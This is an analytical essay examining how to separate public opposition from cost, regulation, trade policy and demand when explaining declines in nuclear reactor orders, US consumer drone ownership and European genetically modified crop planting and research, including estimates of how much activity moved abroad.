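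Allowing for each country's own trend doesn't solve the problem, because that trend is a straight line, whereas American orders rose steeply and then collapsed. The other countries are a useful comparison group only if they faced the same conditions, and many did not. Csereklyei notes that the oil crises barely affected energy use in the Soviet bloc, where the state set prices. Democracies would therefore probably have slowed more than the Soviet bloc even without Chernobyl.

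Csereklyei's evidence that Chernobyl reduced construction outside the United States is stronger than the evidence from working reactors, because construction starts are closer to the decision to build. Neither study reliably estimates how many reactors the accident prevented.

Makarin and colleagues also looked at who might have turned public fear into policy. They compared political donations by American fossil-fuel companies, which compete with nuclear power, with donations by other companies. Fossil-fuel donations rose by about 40% relative to the others in the election cycle of the accident and by 49% over the following decade. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the rise was not significant among companies that donated anything.

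After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel money were more likely to vote against nuclear power, particularly when the vote was close. Before the accident, they had been less likely to. This doesn't prove that the money bought votes, because donors may have been choosing politicians who were already changing their minds. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions also began making more speeches against nuclear power than their colleagues.

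None of this can explain why American companies stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, but it may help explain why they didn't start again. Some of the pressure on officials also came from a competing industry with its own reasons to want fewer reactors, so it wasn't purely a public backlash.

### Opposition that works through cost

Opponents can raise a project's costs by delaying it or persuading officials to change its rules. Cost, treated so far as a rival explanation, can therefore be partly a result of opposition, and an analysis that holds cost constant may hide the opponents' effect.

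Suppose two states each plan ten reactors. In the first, lawsuits and hearings add $400 million to the cost of each reactor, and companies cancel four. In the second, nobody objects, but difficult ground adds the same $400 million, and companies also cancel four. An analyst who compares states with equal costs will find the same number of cancellations in both and conclude that opposition made no difference, even though it caused all four in the first state.

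Benson describes three ways regulation can raise the cost of building nuclear plants. Officials can halt or slow the work, require a more cautious and expensive design, or require a design so different that builders lose the benefit of their experience with the old one. Rules that change during construction are especially costly because workers may have to remove what they have built before replacing it.

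Construction of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California began in 1968 and was essentially complete by 1973, but the plant didn't enter commercial operation until 1985, after major work to protect it from earthquakes. Opponents protested throughout, and state agencies gave them many chances to intervene. It is hard to say how much of the 12-year delay they caused, because regulators might have required the earthquake work even without protests.

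A court ruling can have the same effect on many plants at once. In 1971, the Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee won a case that forced the federal nuclear regulator to change its licensing procedures to comply with a new environmental law. Plants already under construction then faced delays. Orders for new plants kept rising for two more years, so the ruling didn't deter companies immediately, but it may have added to the costs that deterred them later.

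Opponents can also present a safety objection as a financial one. Federal law prevents states from regulating nuclear safety, so California justified its 1970s ban on new plants by citing the unknown cost of storing used fuel. Benson doubts that companies would have built many more plants there without the ban, given how far orders had fallen nationally. But San Diego Gas & Electric lobbied hard for an exemption, which suggests the ban stopped at least one project that its owner still wanted.

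Benson compared the costs of more than 100 American nuclear plants with those of 116 coal plants from roughly the same period. If protest was making nuclear plants expensive, they should have cost more in states where environmental politics was stronger. Coal plants attracted less opposition at the time, so their costs should have differed less between states. The comparison with coal helps account for the fact that some states are expensive places to build anything.

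Nuclear plants cost about 21% more in states whose policies were more liberal by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. For coal plants, the estimated difference was only about 3%. The nuclear plants also took about 8% longer to build. The 21% figure excludes interest, so the delay would have raised their full cost further.

The contrast is weaker than those two numbers suggest. The 95% confidence interval for coal runs from roughly −16% to +27%, so the effect on coal could have been as large as the effect on nuclear plants. All the coal plants in the sample were finished by the late 1970s, while some of the nuclear plants were still under construction in the early 1990s. Benson also had no direct measure of opposition to each plant and used the state's politics instead. The number of environmental groups in a state, which is perhaps a closer measure of organised opposition,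 had no significant link with nuclear costs.

Benson (2022) examined a similar question worldwide. In countries where regional governments were one standard deviation more powerful, reactors took about 9.5% longer to build, or eight months for a typical large reactor. This fits the idea that local politicians give opponents more chances to cause delay. But the link disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. Either differences in design explain the link, or too few countries had built the same models for this comparison to detect it. India fits the theory poorly because it has strong regional governments but still became faster at building its own type of reactor.

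Construction times can also fail to reflect opposition at all. In Japan, opponents defeated nearly half of the proposed nuclear sites, according to research by Daniel Aldrich that Benson cites. Yet the reactors that went ahead took an average of 4.7 years to build, compared with 7.4 years worldwide, perhaps because companies proceeded only where communities had agreed to host them.

In the United States, reactor orders collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't have caused the original collapse. Slower growth in demand and rising costs explain much of it, and earlier opposition probably accounts for part of the rise in costs. The accident then made matters worse for plants still under construction, which Csereklyei notes took longer and cost more to finish because of stricter rules and local resistance after 1979. But some of the new rules dealt with real faults.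 The kind of valve that failed at Three Mile Island had also failed at another American plant 18 months earlier, and the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Regulators would have had reason to respond to that even if the public had stayed calm.

### A checklist for attribution

1. Find the earliest decision on record, such as an order or a loan, and check whether it came before or after the opposition that is supposed to explain it.
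2. Measure the time between that decision and the outcome being counted. With an 11-year lag, a fall in completed projects this year may reflect choices from 11 years ago.
3. List the other things that changed, and test their dates just as strictly. Real interest rates rose too late to explain the fall in American reactor orders.
4. Look for a similar activity that faced the same costs and demand but less opposition. Check the margin of error before concluding that the two behaved differently.
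5. Trace each cost increase to its source. Count it towards opposition if it came from a lawsuit, hearing or rule that opponents won, and would not have happened otherwise.
6. Make the estimate both with and without holding cost constant. The first version leaves out opposition that works through cost, and the second may blame opponents for unrelated increases. A large gap between them means that the answer depends on step 5.
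7. Compare the baseline with what investors were planning. If it contains more projects than anyone had ordered, find out who would have paid for the rest.
8. Identify who was applying the pressure. Residents may drop their objections once a project is safer or further away, but a competitor will probably not.

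## Separating opposition from regulation and trade policy in consumer drones

Causes are harder to separate for consumer drones than for American reactors, where the order of events ruled out one popular explanation. With drones, four possible causes overlapped: neighbours objected to them, officials made rules for flying them, hobbyists lost interest, and the federal government restricted foreign-made aircraft, especially those made by the Chinese company DJI.

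### What people objected to

Many Americans disliked the idea of drones overhead before they had seen one. Monmouth University Poll (2012) found that 42% would be very concerned about their privacy if police flew drones with cameras, and the figure rose to 49% a year later. Opinion depended heavily on the purpose of the flight. In 2012, 80% supported using drones for search and rescue, but 67% opposed using them to issue speeding tickets.

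The objections extended to private drones. In a Pew survey described in EPIC's *Pew Survey Finds Opposition to Drones, Robots, and Google Glass* (2014), 63% said that letting personal and commercial drones fly through most American airspace would be a change for the worse. That December, the Associated Press's *Americans oppose drone use 2-to-1, poll finds* reported that 43% opposed commercial drones and 21% favoured them. Only 23% favoured flying small drones for fun, and 3% had done it.

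By mid-2017, 8% of Americans owned a drone, even though 54% thought drones should not be allowed near people's homes, according to Pew Research Center (2017).

Later surveys about drone delivery found very different levels of concern. In the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans are worried about unregulated drone delivery services* (2024), 70% worried that many drones would disturb their neighbourhood and might be unsafe, and 77% wanted states and cities to be free to set stricter rules. Nelsen (2021) describes a Virginia Tech survey in which noise was the most common complaint, but only 17% mentioned it, and three-quarters of those people still felt positive about drone delivery.

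Much of this gap probably comes from how the questions were asked. Vanderbilt's researchers, who were arguing for regulation, had people choose between two statements, one of which expressed a worry. The Virginia Tech researchers let people name their own complaints, which usually produces lower rates of concern. They also surveyed a community where the delivery company Wing already operated, so people were judging a service they knew. Wing helped pay for the survey's development, according to SciTechDaily.

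### The rules that followed

State politicians responded quickly. In 2013, 43 states considered drone bills and eight passed them, according to the ACLU (2013), a civil liberties group. Most of the new laws required police to get a warrant before gathering evidence with a drone. Virginia barred most police use until July 2015, with exceptions such as search and rescue, according to UAS Vision's *American States with UAS Legislation*. Because these early laws mainly restricted the police, they can't have had much direct effect on sales to hobbyists.

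Federal rules did affect hobbyists. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring owners of drones weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms to register and pay $5. A court suspended the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December. Since March 2024 the FAA has also fully enforced Remote ID, a rule requiring most of these drones to broadcast their identity and location.

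### What happened to the fleet

The FAA's early forecasts for hobby drones were far too high. In 2016 it expected annual sales of all drones to reach 7 million by 2020, according to NBAA (2016), a business aviation association. It then began forecasting the size of the fleet instead. The table shows its forecasts for hobby drones, as reported by UAS Vision for 2017, JD Supra for 2018 and the FAA itself from 2019.

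| Forecast made in | Starting count | Expected fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.1 million (2016) | over 3.5 million by 2021 |
| 2018 | 1.1 million (2017) | 2.4 million by 2022 |
| 2019 | 1.2 million (2018) | 1.4 million by 2023 |
| 2022 | 1.58 million (2021) | 1.81 million by 2026 |
| 2026 | 1.55 million (2025, active drones only) | 1.62 million by 2030 |

Comparing the drone fleet with the 2017 and 2019 forecasts doesn't measure public opposition. In 2021 the fleet was 55% smaller than the 2017 forecast, a shortfall of almost 2 million drones. There was no shortfall against the 2019 forecast, because the fleet had passed 1.4 million by the end of 2020, three years earlier than forecast.

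The starting counts are more useful because they suggest that growth nearly stopped in 2017. The 2017 count is unreliable because registration was suspended for seven months that year, but the fleet was still only 1.2 million drones a year later.

The last two rows count different things, so their similar figures don't show that the market held steady from 2021 to 2025. The 2021 figure includes drones whose owners had let their registration lapse. The 2025 figure counts only owners with a valid registration, multiplied by about three drones each, based on a survey. The FAA's low estimates are the most comparable, since they count only current registrations and assume roughly one drone per owner. They fell by about a third, from 607,000 in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022) to 410,000 in the 2026 edition. New owner registrations also fell, from about 10,300 a month in 2021 to 5,810 in 2024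 and 4,782 in 2025.

Commercial drones did much better. In 2019 the FAA forecast 835,000 by 2023, and the actual total was just over 842,000, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Contrasting fortunes for drone and AAM sectors in new FAA traffic forecast*. Under the stricter count of current registrations, there were 424,516 at the end of 2025, about 24,000 more than a year earlier. The FAA expects about 541,000 by 2030, although new registrations have started to fall.

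### Testing the four explanations

Public disapproval of drones was already high in 2014, when the hobby was about to boom, so it can't by itself explain why the hobby stopped growing three years later. It also doesn't explain why commercial drones kept growing, since people opposed those by two to one, and a neighbour who hears a drone usually can't tell whether its pilot is being paid. The comparison between hobby and commercial drones is imperfect because many commercial flights take place over farms and building sites, where few people are around to complain. The two groups also overlap. In the FAA's 2025 survey, 27% of operators in the commercial registry had flown only for fun.

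Hobbyists don't have to register drones under 250 grams, so if registration and Remote ID were driving people away, some buyers should have switched to these lighter drones. But imports of them fell from 655,700 in 2023 to 310,000 in 2024, the year full enforcement of Remote ID began. New registrations of heavier drones fell by only 4% that year. Many of the light drones are toys, so their buyers may not be typical, but there is little sign in these figures that the rules caused the decline.

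The 2017 suspension of registration is almost useless for separating the effect of public opposition from that of regulation, although it looks like a better experiment. Registrations are the main measure of the hobby, so the court ruling that suspended the rule also disrupted the data.

Saturation fits the period before 2025 best. In 2022 the FAA predicted that the hobby fleet would level off within five years, as prices stopped falling so fast and early buyers got bored. It also thought the pandemic had brought in people looking for something to do outdoors. Registrations last three years, and the number of owners leaving the registry peaked in 2023, three years after the pandemic began. The remaining owners are keener, reporting an average of 4.9 drones each in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2024. However, the registry doesn't record why people leave, so it can't be used to distinguish owners who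 gave up because neighbours kept complaining from those who got bored.

Saturation is a less convincing explanation for 2025, when total drone imports fell by nearly 75%, to about 56,000. Imports of drones between 250 grams and 25 kilograms fell from 155,000 to 42,000. (The FAA also gives 85,500 for 2025, but its breakdown by country adds up to the lower figure.) Malaysia supplied 56% of these drones in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. A loss of customer interest would not normally nearly eliminate one country's exports while Taiwan's and South Korea's continued, so supply probably changed.

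The FAA partly blames higher prices, noting that the average value of an imported drone rose from $1,800 to $4,600. Some of that rise came from a change in the mix of imports. Drones under 250 grams, which are mostly cheap, fell from two-thirds of imports to 17%, and that shift would have raised the average even if no model had become more expensive.

### The restrictions on DJI

DJI had about 70% of the global drone market in 2024, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*. In late 2024 Congress gave the government a year to review the security of DJI's products. If no security agency cleared them, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, would have to add them to its "Covered List" of security risks. New models on that list can't get the FCC approval they need to be sold in the United States.

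DJI asked five agencies to carry out the review, but none of them began it, according to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026). On 22 December 2025, the FCC went beyond what Congress had required and added all foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List. Most other foreign companies can avoid the listing by moving production to the United States, but DJI and another manufacturer, Autel, can't, according to *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. The FCC then exempted some foreign drones and parts until 1 January 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Exempts Certain Drones and Components from Covered List* (2026).

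According to Commercial UAV News, the listing does not cover models that the FCC had already approved, so shops can still sell them. Two proposals from summer 2026 would change this. In July the FCC proposed to stop imports and marketing of approved equipment from nine companies, though owners could keep flying drones they already had (sUAS News, *Rupprecht Law*, 2026). In August it proposed to bar approved DJI models with thermal cameras, laser sensors or spraying equipment (Popa, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, 2026). On 1 December, Timm still described the wider bans as proposals (*The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, 2026).

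DJI challenged the FCC listing in court in February 2026. In a separate case, it is contesting its place on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. In August an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider that case, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026).

The FCC listing can't have caused the fall in imports in 2025, because it came nine days before the end of the year. The expectation of a ban might have lowered imports by making shops reluctant to commit to a supplier that could soon lose access to the market, but it could also have raised them by leading importers to stock up. The United States also increased tariffs on many countries in 2025, and annual totals can't separate the effect of tariffs from the effect of an expected ban.

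None of these restrictions is good evidence of a public backlash. Officials cited national security, not noise or privacy, and in June 2025 the government issued an order called "Unleashing American Drone Dominance". It wants Americans to fly more drones, but ones made by other companies. If American manufacturers fill the gap, DJI will lose sales but the market won't shrink much. Filling the gap could take a while, because most of those manufacturers still depend on Chinese batteries, motors and other parts, according to the FAA.

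### Three places where opponents acted directly

In February 2013 Seattle's mayor, Mike McGinn, ordered the police to give up two camera drones after residents and privacy advocates protested, as HeraldNet's *Mayor ends Seattle police drone efforts* reported. A federal grant had paid for the drones, which cost $41,000 each. McGinn also said the programme "just wasn't a priority", according to KUOW's *Seattle Grounds Police Drones Program*, which noted that the timing could matter for his re-election. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the decision a blueprint for local activism.

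Getting rid of the drones took more than a year. McGinn had said they would go back to the manufacturer, but according to ACLU of Washington's *Have you wondered where Seattle's police drones are?*, the manufacturer refused to take them. The police said a return would not have recovered enough money to repay the grant. Seattle Police Department's *SPD UAVs Leave Seattle to Try to Make It In Hollywood* (2014) announced in June that both drones now belonged to the Los Angeles police. Protests followed there too, and the Los Angeles police put the drones into storage. Counting the transfer as leakage would be a mistake, because the flying did not move to Los Angeles with the drones.

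In Canberra, opposition changed where and how Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent, operated. Wing began trials in the suburb of Bonython in 2018. Residents campaigned against the noise, and the local legislature held an inquiry. Wing worked on a quieter drone and opened a commercial service in the north of the city in 2019. It left Canberra in 2023 but continued in Logan, Queensland, where it was already much busier. The four-year gap and the stronger business in Logan make it hard to attribute the closure to the campaign.

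Amazon began drone deliveries in College Station, Texas, in December 2022. When it asked for permission in 2024 to increase its flights from 200 to 469 a day, residents complained about the noise and the mayor wrote to the FAA to object. Amazon then told the city it would look for another site and not renew its lease, which ran until 2025. Opposition very likely contributed to that decision. Amazon started deliveries near Phoenix, Arizona, in late 2024, but it had announced that plan before the mayor wrote his letter, so it did not move those flights from Texas.

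### What a better test would need

In all three places, opponents stopped or moved a particular operation run by a single organisation. They did not have to persuade thousands of hobbyists to stop buying drones, and the national figures show no clear sign that anyone persuaded them.

Opposition could still have reduced sales without showing up in those figures. If disapproval put off 10% of buyers every year, sales would be lower throughout but would rise and fall at the usual times, so no date would stand out. Opposition may also have slowed the federal rules. At the end of 2014 the FAA still prohibited almost all commercial drone flights, and the Associated Press expected new rules to take another two or three years. Some of the FAA's caution was about collisions with airliners, which officials would have worried about even without public opposition.

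Comparing towns would be more informative. The FAA maps drone registrations by zip code, so a researcher could check whether registrations grew more slowly in towns that restricted drones than in similar towns that didn't. The hard part would be finding towns that passed restrictions for reasons unrelated to how many drones people there were already flying.

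## Tracing activity that moves in genetically modified crops

Europe's turn against genetically modified crops has a clear date to test, which drone sales lacked. The European Union (EU) approved a modified crop in October 1998 and then no others for more than five years, while farmers in the Americas planted more of them every season. Testing whether Europe's part of the market moved abroad requires looking at planting, research and trade separately, because a company can move a laboratory to another country but a farmer can't move a field.

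### How Europe stopped approving new crops

Europe was active in genetically modified crops early on. Graff and Hamdan-Livramento (2019) report in *The Global Roots of Innovation in Plant Biotechnology* that Belgium, France and the United Kingdom were among the five countries responsible for nearly 95% of all releases of modified crops in the early 1990s. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a labelled purée made from modified tomatoes, and it sold well.

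Public opinion changed within three years. In March 1996 the British government admitted that beef from cattle with mad cow disease had probably given people a fatal brain disease, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. The first American modified soybeans arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers couldn't easily avoid them. Greenpeace and other groups protested, and some activists later tore up trial fields. Between 1996 and 1999, support for modified crops fell in every EU country except Spain and Austria, according to a European Commission press release reproduced by Times Higher Education, *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003).

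Retailers acted before governments did. The British frozen-food chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and the other large British chains followed in 1999. Once one supermarket advertised food without modified ingredients, its rivals risked losing customers if they kept using them, and had little to gain because the ingredients made food neither tastier nor noticeably cheaper. The tomato purée also disappeared, although people had been buying it.

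In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend all applications until the EU had a stricter law that also covered labelling and the tracing of modified ingredients. Germany and Belgium joined them in October 2001, according to Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*. No law imposed this de facto moratorium, but the first five countries had enough votes between them to block approvals. In a 2002 survey of 16,500 Europeans, these five countries were among the six where the public, on average, opposed modified crops.

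The moratorium's length depends on which approvals one counts. Graff and Hamdan-Livramento date it from 1993 to 2003, but the EU was still approving crops in 1998. It lasted five years and seven months if measured from the last approval, in October 1998, to May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. A World Trade Organization panel, ruling on a complaint from the United States, Canada and Argentina, found a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. But the EU did not approve another modified crop for planting until March 2010, more than 11 years after the last one.

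### The fall in field trials

Before applying to sell a modified crop, a company tests it on small outdoor plots. The moratorium didn't forbid these trials, but it removed much of the reason to pay for them. Anyone planning a trial in the EU had to notify the national government first, and Lheureux and Menrad counted 1,687 notifications from 1991 to 2001. Peter Mitchell reported in Nature Biotechnology that notifications fell 76%, from a peak of 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001 (reposted by GMWatch as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, 2003). The estimate for 2002 was 33.

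American trials didn't collapse in the same way, so a worldwide loss of interest is an unlikely cause. Mitchell put them at 900 to 1,100 a year. This isn't directly comparable with the European count, because American researchers had to notify the government of a trial every year, whereas one European notification could cover several years and lasted 2.6 years on average. If Europe had kept receiving 254 notifications a year, about 660 trials (254 × 2.6) would have been running at any time. By that measure, Europe at its peak had perhaps two-thirds as much activity as the United States, rather than the quarter implied by the raw counts. At 61 notifications a year, the number running would settle at about 160.

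Even this adjustment is rough, because one notification can also cover several sites. But it does show that European fieldwork fell more slowly than notifications because trials that began in 1998 were often still running in 2000.

After 1999, support for modified crops stopped falling in France and Germany and rose in every other EU country except Italy, yet notifications kept dropping. Companies were planning for approvals and sales several years away, so a small rise in public support gave them little reason to resume.

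The European Commission's research centre also asked companies, universities and public institutes about their projects in early 2002. Of those that replied, 39% had cancelled research on modified organisms in the previous four years. The figure was 61% among private respondents. Around 22% named legal uncertainty as their main reason, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. Others cited low public acceptance or doubts about the future market. Universities and public institutes more often blamed a lack of funding or scientific difficulties.

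These answers support the link with the moratorium, but they can't show how large that link was. Companies cancel research projects in ordinary years too, and the published summaries don't include a normal rate. A large company that dropped one project out of fifty counts the same as a small one that dropped its only project. The reasons also overlap, since ministers created the legal uncertainty partly in response to the lack of public acceptance.

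The researchers expected trials to surge once new EU laws replaced the moratorium, but they never did. Testbiotech, a German campaign group critical of genetic engineering, reports in *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026) that there have been very few applications to test transgenic plants (those with genes from unrelated species) for some time. A forecaster in 2003 who assumed the moratorium would only delay research in Europe would have been badly wrong.

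### Where the planting went

The crops spread quickly outside Europe. The areas below come from *Pocket K No. 16* (2020), a factsheet from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the technology. The trial figures are those Mitchell reported.

| Year | World area of modified crops (million hectares) | EU trial notifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 27.8 | 254 |
| 2001 | 52.6 | 61 |
| 2002 | 58.7 | 33 (estimate) |

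The global area of genetically modified crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 81 million in 2004, the year the moratorium ended. It reached a record 216 million in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Brazil had 70 million hectares, and China's area grew by 79% in a year. In the United States, which has the largest area, planting fell by 0.2%, probably because there was little left to convert. Modified varieties already covered 94% of American maize fields and 96% of soybean fields in 2024 (Allmark, 2025, *When Law Governs Science*).

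The EU allows farmers to grow only one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810. It covers fewer than 100,000 hectares, less than 1% of the EU's maize area, mostly in Spain and Portugal. Spain's plantings grew by 40% in 2024, according to Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025), but from a very low level.

Leakage is the share of the gross loss that moved elsewhere. Calculating it first requires an estimate of what European farmers would have planted. Spanish farmers, who were free to use MON 810, grew it on roughly 30% of their maize land at times in the 2010s. The EU has about 9 million hectares of grain maize. If farmers across the EU had matched the Spanish share, they would have planted about 2.7 million hectares, so the gross loss is about 2.6 million after subtracting what they did plant. Including modified oilseed rape and sugar beet, both common in the early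 European trials, would increase the estimate.

Nearly all of the growth in genetically modified crops in the rest of the world would have happened even if Europe had not turned them away, because American and Brazilian farmers adopted the seeds to control their own weeds and insects. Counting all of that growth as leakage would therefore greatly overstate it. The world area rose by 188 million hectares between 1998 and 2025, and dividing that increase by Europe's loss would put leakage at 72, or 72 hectares planted elsewhere for each hectare Europe turned away.

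World totals are also too imprecise to reveal a movement of this size. For 2024, AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) reports 209.8 million hectares, while Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops* quotes an ISAAA figure of 218.7 million. The difference is more than three times the assumed European loss.

European farmers who couldn't plant modified maize planted ordinary maize, so imports would have been needed only to make up any difference in yield. Suppose modified maize would have yielded 10% more, and imports from modified fields abroad with similar yields made up the whole difference. The displaced planting would then be 10% of 2.6 million hectares, or 0.26 million hectares, and leakage would be 0.1.

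A higher yield gain would raise that figure. *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology* (de Grazia, Rada and Graff) cites a review of 147 studies in which modified crops yielded 21% more on average. Using 21% puts leakage at about 0.2. That yield gain is probably too high for Europe, because many of the studies come from poorer countries where farmers had fewer other ways to control pests. If MON 810 would have brought no extra yield on most European farms, leakage is close to zero. On any of these assumptions, most of the lost planting was replaced by conventional seed and did not move elsewhere.

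Romania is an exception. It grew more than 100,000 hectares of modified soybeans in 2006 but had to stop when it joined the EU in January 2007, because the EU had never approved that soybean for planting. Many farmers gave up soybeans because weeds were harder to control without the modified variety, and imports met more of the country's needs. Leakage was probably much higher there than for maize.

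### Soybeans that Europe kept buying

European farms feed their pigs, poultry and cattle on imported soy, most of it genetically modified. The EU buys roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal in a typical year, mainly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States. It approved imports of the main American modified variety in 1996, before the moratorium, and the trade continued throughout. Food that contains modified soy needs a label in the EU, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate it do not. A supermarket could therefore remove modified ingredients from its products and still sell meat from animals fed on modified soy.

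Most of these imports are not leakage. Europe grew few soybeans before modified ones existed, partly because of its climate, and would have imported feed anyway. The opposition never stopped this part of the market, so there was no lost activity to move. De Grazia and colleagues found that 74% of approvals for modified crops worldwide between 1992 and 2024 were for import, which suggests that governments are often more willing to let people use these crops than to let farmers grow them.

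The backlash therefore stopped nearly all planting of modified crops in Europe, but it hardly reduced the tonnage that Europe uses.

### Where the research went

Research is easier to move than farmland. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* reported that board member Stefan Marcinowski blamed a "lack of acceptance for this technology in many parts of Europe" among consumers, farmers and politicians. BASF expected to cut 140 jobs in Europe and planned to close sites in Gatersleben, Germany, and Svalöv, Sweden.

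A restriction can go on affecting decisions long after it formally ends. BASF left almost eight years after the moratorium ended. One of its products was Amflora, a potato with altered starch for industrial use. Its developers applied for approval in 1996, the EU granted it in March 2010, and BASF gave up on selling the potato less than two years later.

Opposition was probably not the only reason for the move. BASF already had plant biotechnology researchers in North Carolina, where the business had operated since 1998, and BASF (2012) described the new headquarters as a better fit with its main markets in North and South America. The following month, the company announced a $33 million investment at the site. With most of its customers in the Americas, the business might eventually have moved its managers there even if Europeans had been indifferent rather than opposed.

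BASF did not move all of the work. It kept research in Ghent and Berlin, according to Spudman's *BASF moving subsidiary & stopping GM development* (2012). It stopped developing products meant only for European fields, including Amflora, two other starch potatoes and Fortuna, a potato that resisted the disease late blight. Those projects did not restart in North Carolina, because a potato bred for European growers has few customers there. In 2015 BASF invested about €150 million in plant biotechnology, but that total covers research sites around the world, so it doesn't show how much of that spending had once been in Europe.

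Field trials give a rough estimate of leakage for research as a whole. If Europe had kept receiving 254 notifications a year instead of 61, it would have had 193 more each year, or about 500 more trials running at any time after adjusting for their length. American trials ran at 900 to 1,100 a year. If the European moratorium caused the whole increase from 900 to 1,100, 200 trials moved and leakage was 0.4. If half of that increase would have happened anyway, leakage was 0.2.

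Both figures depend on treating the bottom of the American range as a baseline, which nobody has established. They also leave out other countries. Lheureux and Menrad note that trials were increasing in much of Asia, Africa and South America, and that China had the largest plant biotechnology research capacity outside the United States. Some of that growth may have replaced European work, though China was building its own industry for its own farmers. A range of 0.2 to 0.4 is a reasonable starting estimate and is consistent with BASF's decision to move research with worldwide uses and abandon projects that only made sense in Europe.

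### Losses that spread

So far, activity that Europe turned away has either moved or disappeared. Opposition in one place can also reduce activity in places where few people objected, when a product has to sell in many countries to recover its development cost.

Companies spent an average of $136 million to develop and commercialise each modified crop between 2008 and 2012, according to de Grazia and colleagues. Suppose a company facing that cost expects a new crop to earn $72 million in Europe and $108 million elsewhere, before subtracting the cost. The total of $180 million is enough to justify the project. If opposition closes the European market, the remaining $108 million is less than the cost, so the company cancels the crop everywhere. The gross loss in Europe is $72 million, and other countries lose $108 million. Displaced activity is therefore −$108 million, leakage is −1.5, and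 the net loss is $180 million, two and a half times the loss in Europe.

Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett looked for a similar pattern in crops designed to improve the product, such as slower-ripening fruit or more nutritious food, rather than to help farmers control weeds or insects. They traced the history of 558 such innovations and found that activity levelled off around 1998 and then declined, when they would have expected it to keep growing. UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* reports that Zilberman linked the decline most closely to Europe's halt in approvals and its effect on regulators in other countries.

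If the study's findings are right, the moratorium held back products that might have won over the public. Shoppers had little reason to accept even a very small risk so that farmers could spray less often, but they might have accepted one for healthier cooking oil. However, the Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry group, helped pay for the study, and the group's members stood to benefit from a finding that regulation was blocking useful products.

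The dates also allow other explanations. Lheureux and Menrad found that European trials of quality traits had been declining since 1995, three years before approvals stopped. Similar trials declined in the United States too. Lheureux and Menrad point to the cost of growing these crops and keeping them separate from ordinary ones until they reach the buyer. A weed-resistant soybean for the general market doesn't need that separation. Breeders had also produced some of the same qualities by conventional methods, but high costs kept them from spreading. The first modified food on sale in the United States, a slow-softening tomato called Flavr Savr, failed in the late 1990s largely because it was expensive to produce.

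Very few quality traits would have reached farmers even without the moratorium. Of the 560 that Graff and his colleagues examined in related work, only five did. With so few successes, it is hard to tell how many more the moratorium prevented. It may well have discouraged a field that was already struggling, but the evidence that it started the decline is weak.

### Potatoes and wheat in North America

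Two crops from the American company Monsanto provide more direct evidence that losses can spread, because the buyers who refused them can be identified. In the mid-1990s Monsanto began selling NewLeaf, a potato that made its own insecticide against the Colorado potato beetle. American regulators had approved it and farmers were planting it, but in 1999 and 2000 McDonald's and large processors such as McCain told growers they didn't want modified potatoes. Monsanto stopped selling NewLeaf in 2001.

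Most American shoppers had never refused a NewLeaf potato, and many had probably eaten one without knowing. The companies that make and sell fries rejected it to protect brands they also used in Europe and Japan. A few of them buy so much of the harvest that their decision was enough to end the product. Growers whose potatoes McCain won't take can't easily find another buyer of that size.

NewLeaf also had to compete with imidacloprid, a new insecticide that came onto the market at about the same time and killed the beetle very effectively. Growers could give up the modified potato without losing much, so they had little reason to fight for it. The processors might have faced more resistance if the beetle had still been destroying crops.

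Genetically modified wheat failed before it went on sale. At the end of 2002 Monsanto asked American and Canadian regulators to approve a spring wheat that tolerated its weedkiller Roundup. Both countries export much of their wheat, and millers in Europe and Japan warned that they wouldn't buy the modified kind. The Canadian Wheat Board, which then sold western Canadian farmers' wheat abroad, opposed it too. Even farmers who never planned to grow it had reason to worry, since grain elevators mix wheat from many farms and a buyer might reject the whole batch.

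Monsanto shelved the wheat in May 2004. It cited the shrinking area of spring wheat as well as the market's reluctance, and said it would put more of its research into maize, cotton and oilseeds. European and Japanese opposition thus helped cause a loss of wheat work in North America. Some of the money moved to other crops rather than other countries, so a tally of wheat trials by country would not have shown the move.

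Modified maize and soybeans spread through the same countries in the same years. American farmers had already planted these crops widely by the time European retailers turned against them, so buyers would have had to pay extra for a separate, unmodified supply. Most of the harvest also went into animal feed, oil and processed ingredients, where consumers saw neither the crop nor a brand name on it. Because Europe kept buying modified soy for feed, American and Argentine farmers could plant it without losing that market, an assurance that wheat growers did not have.

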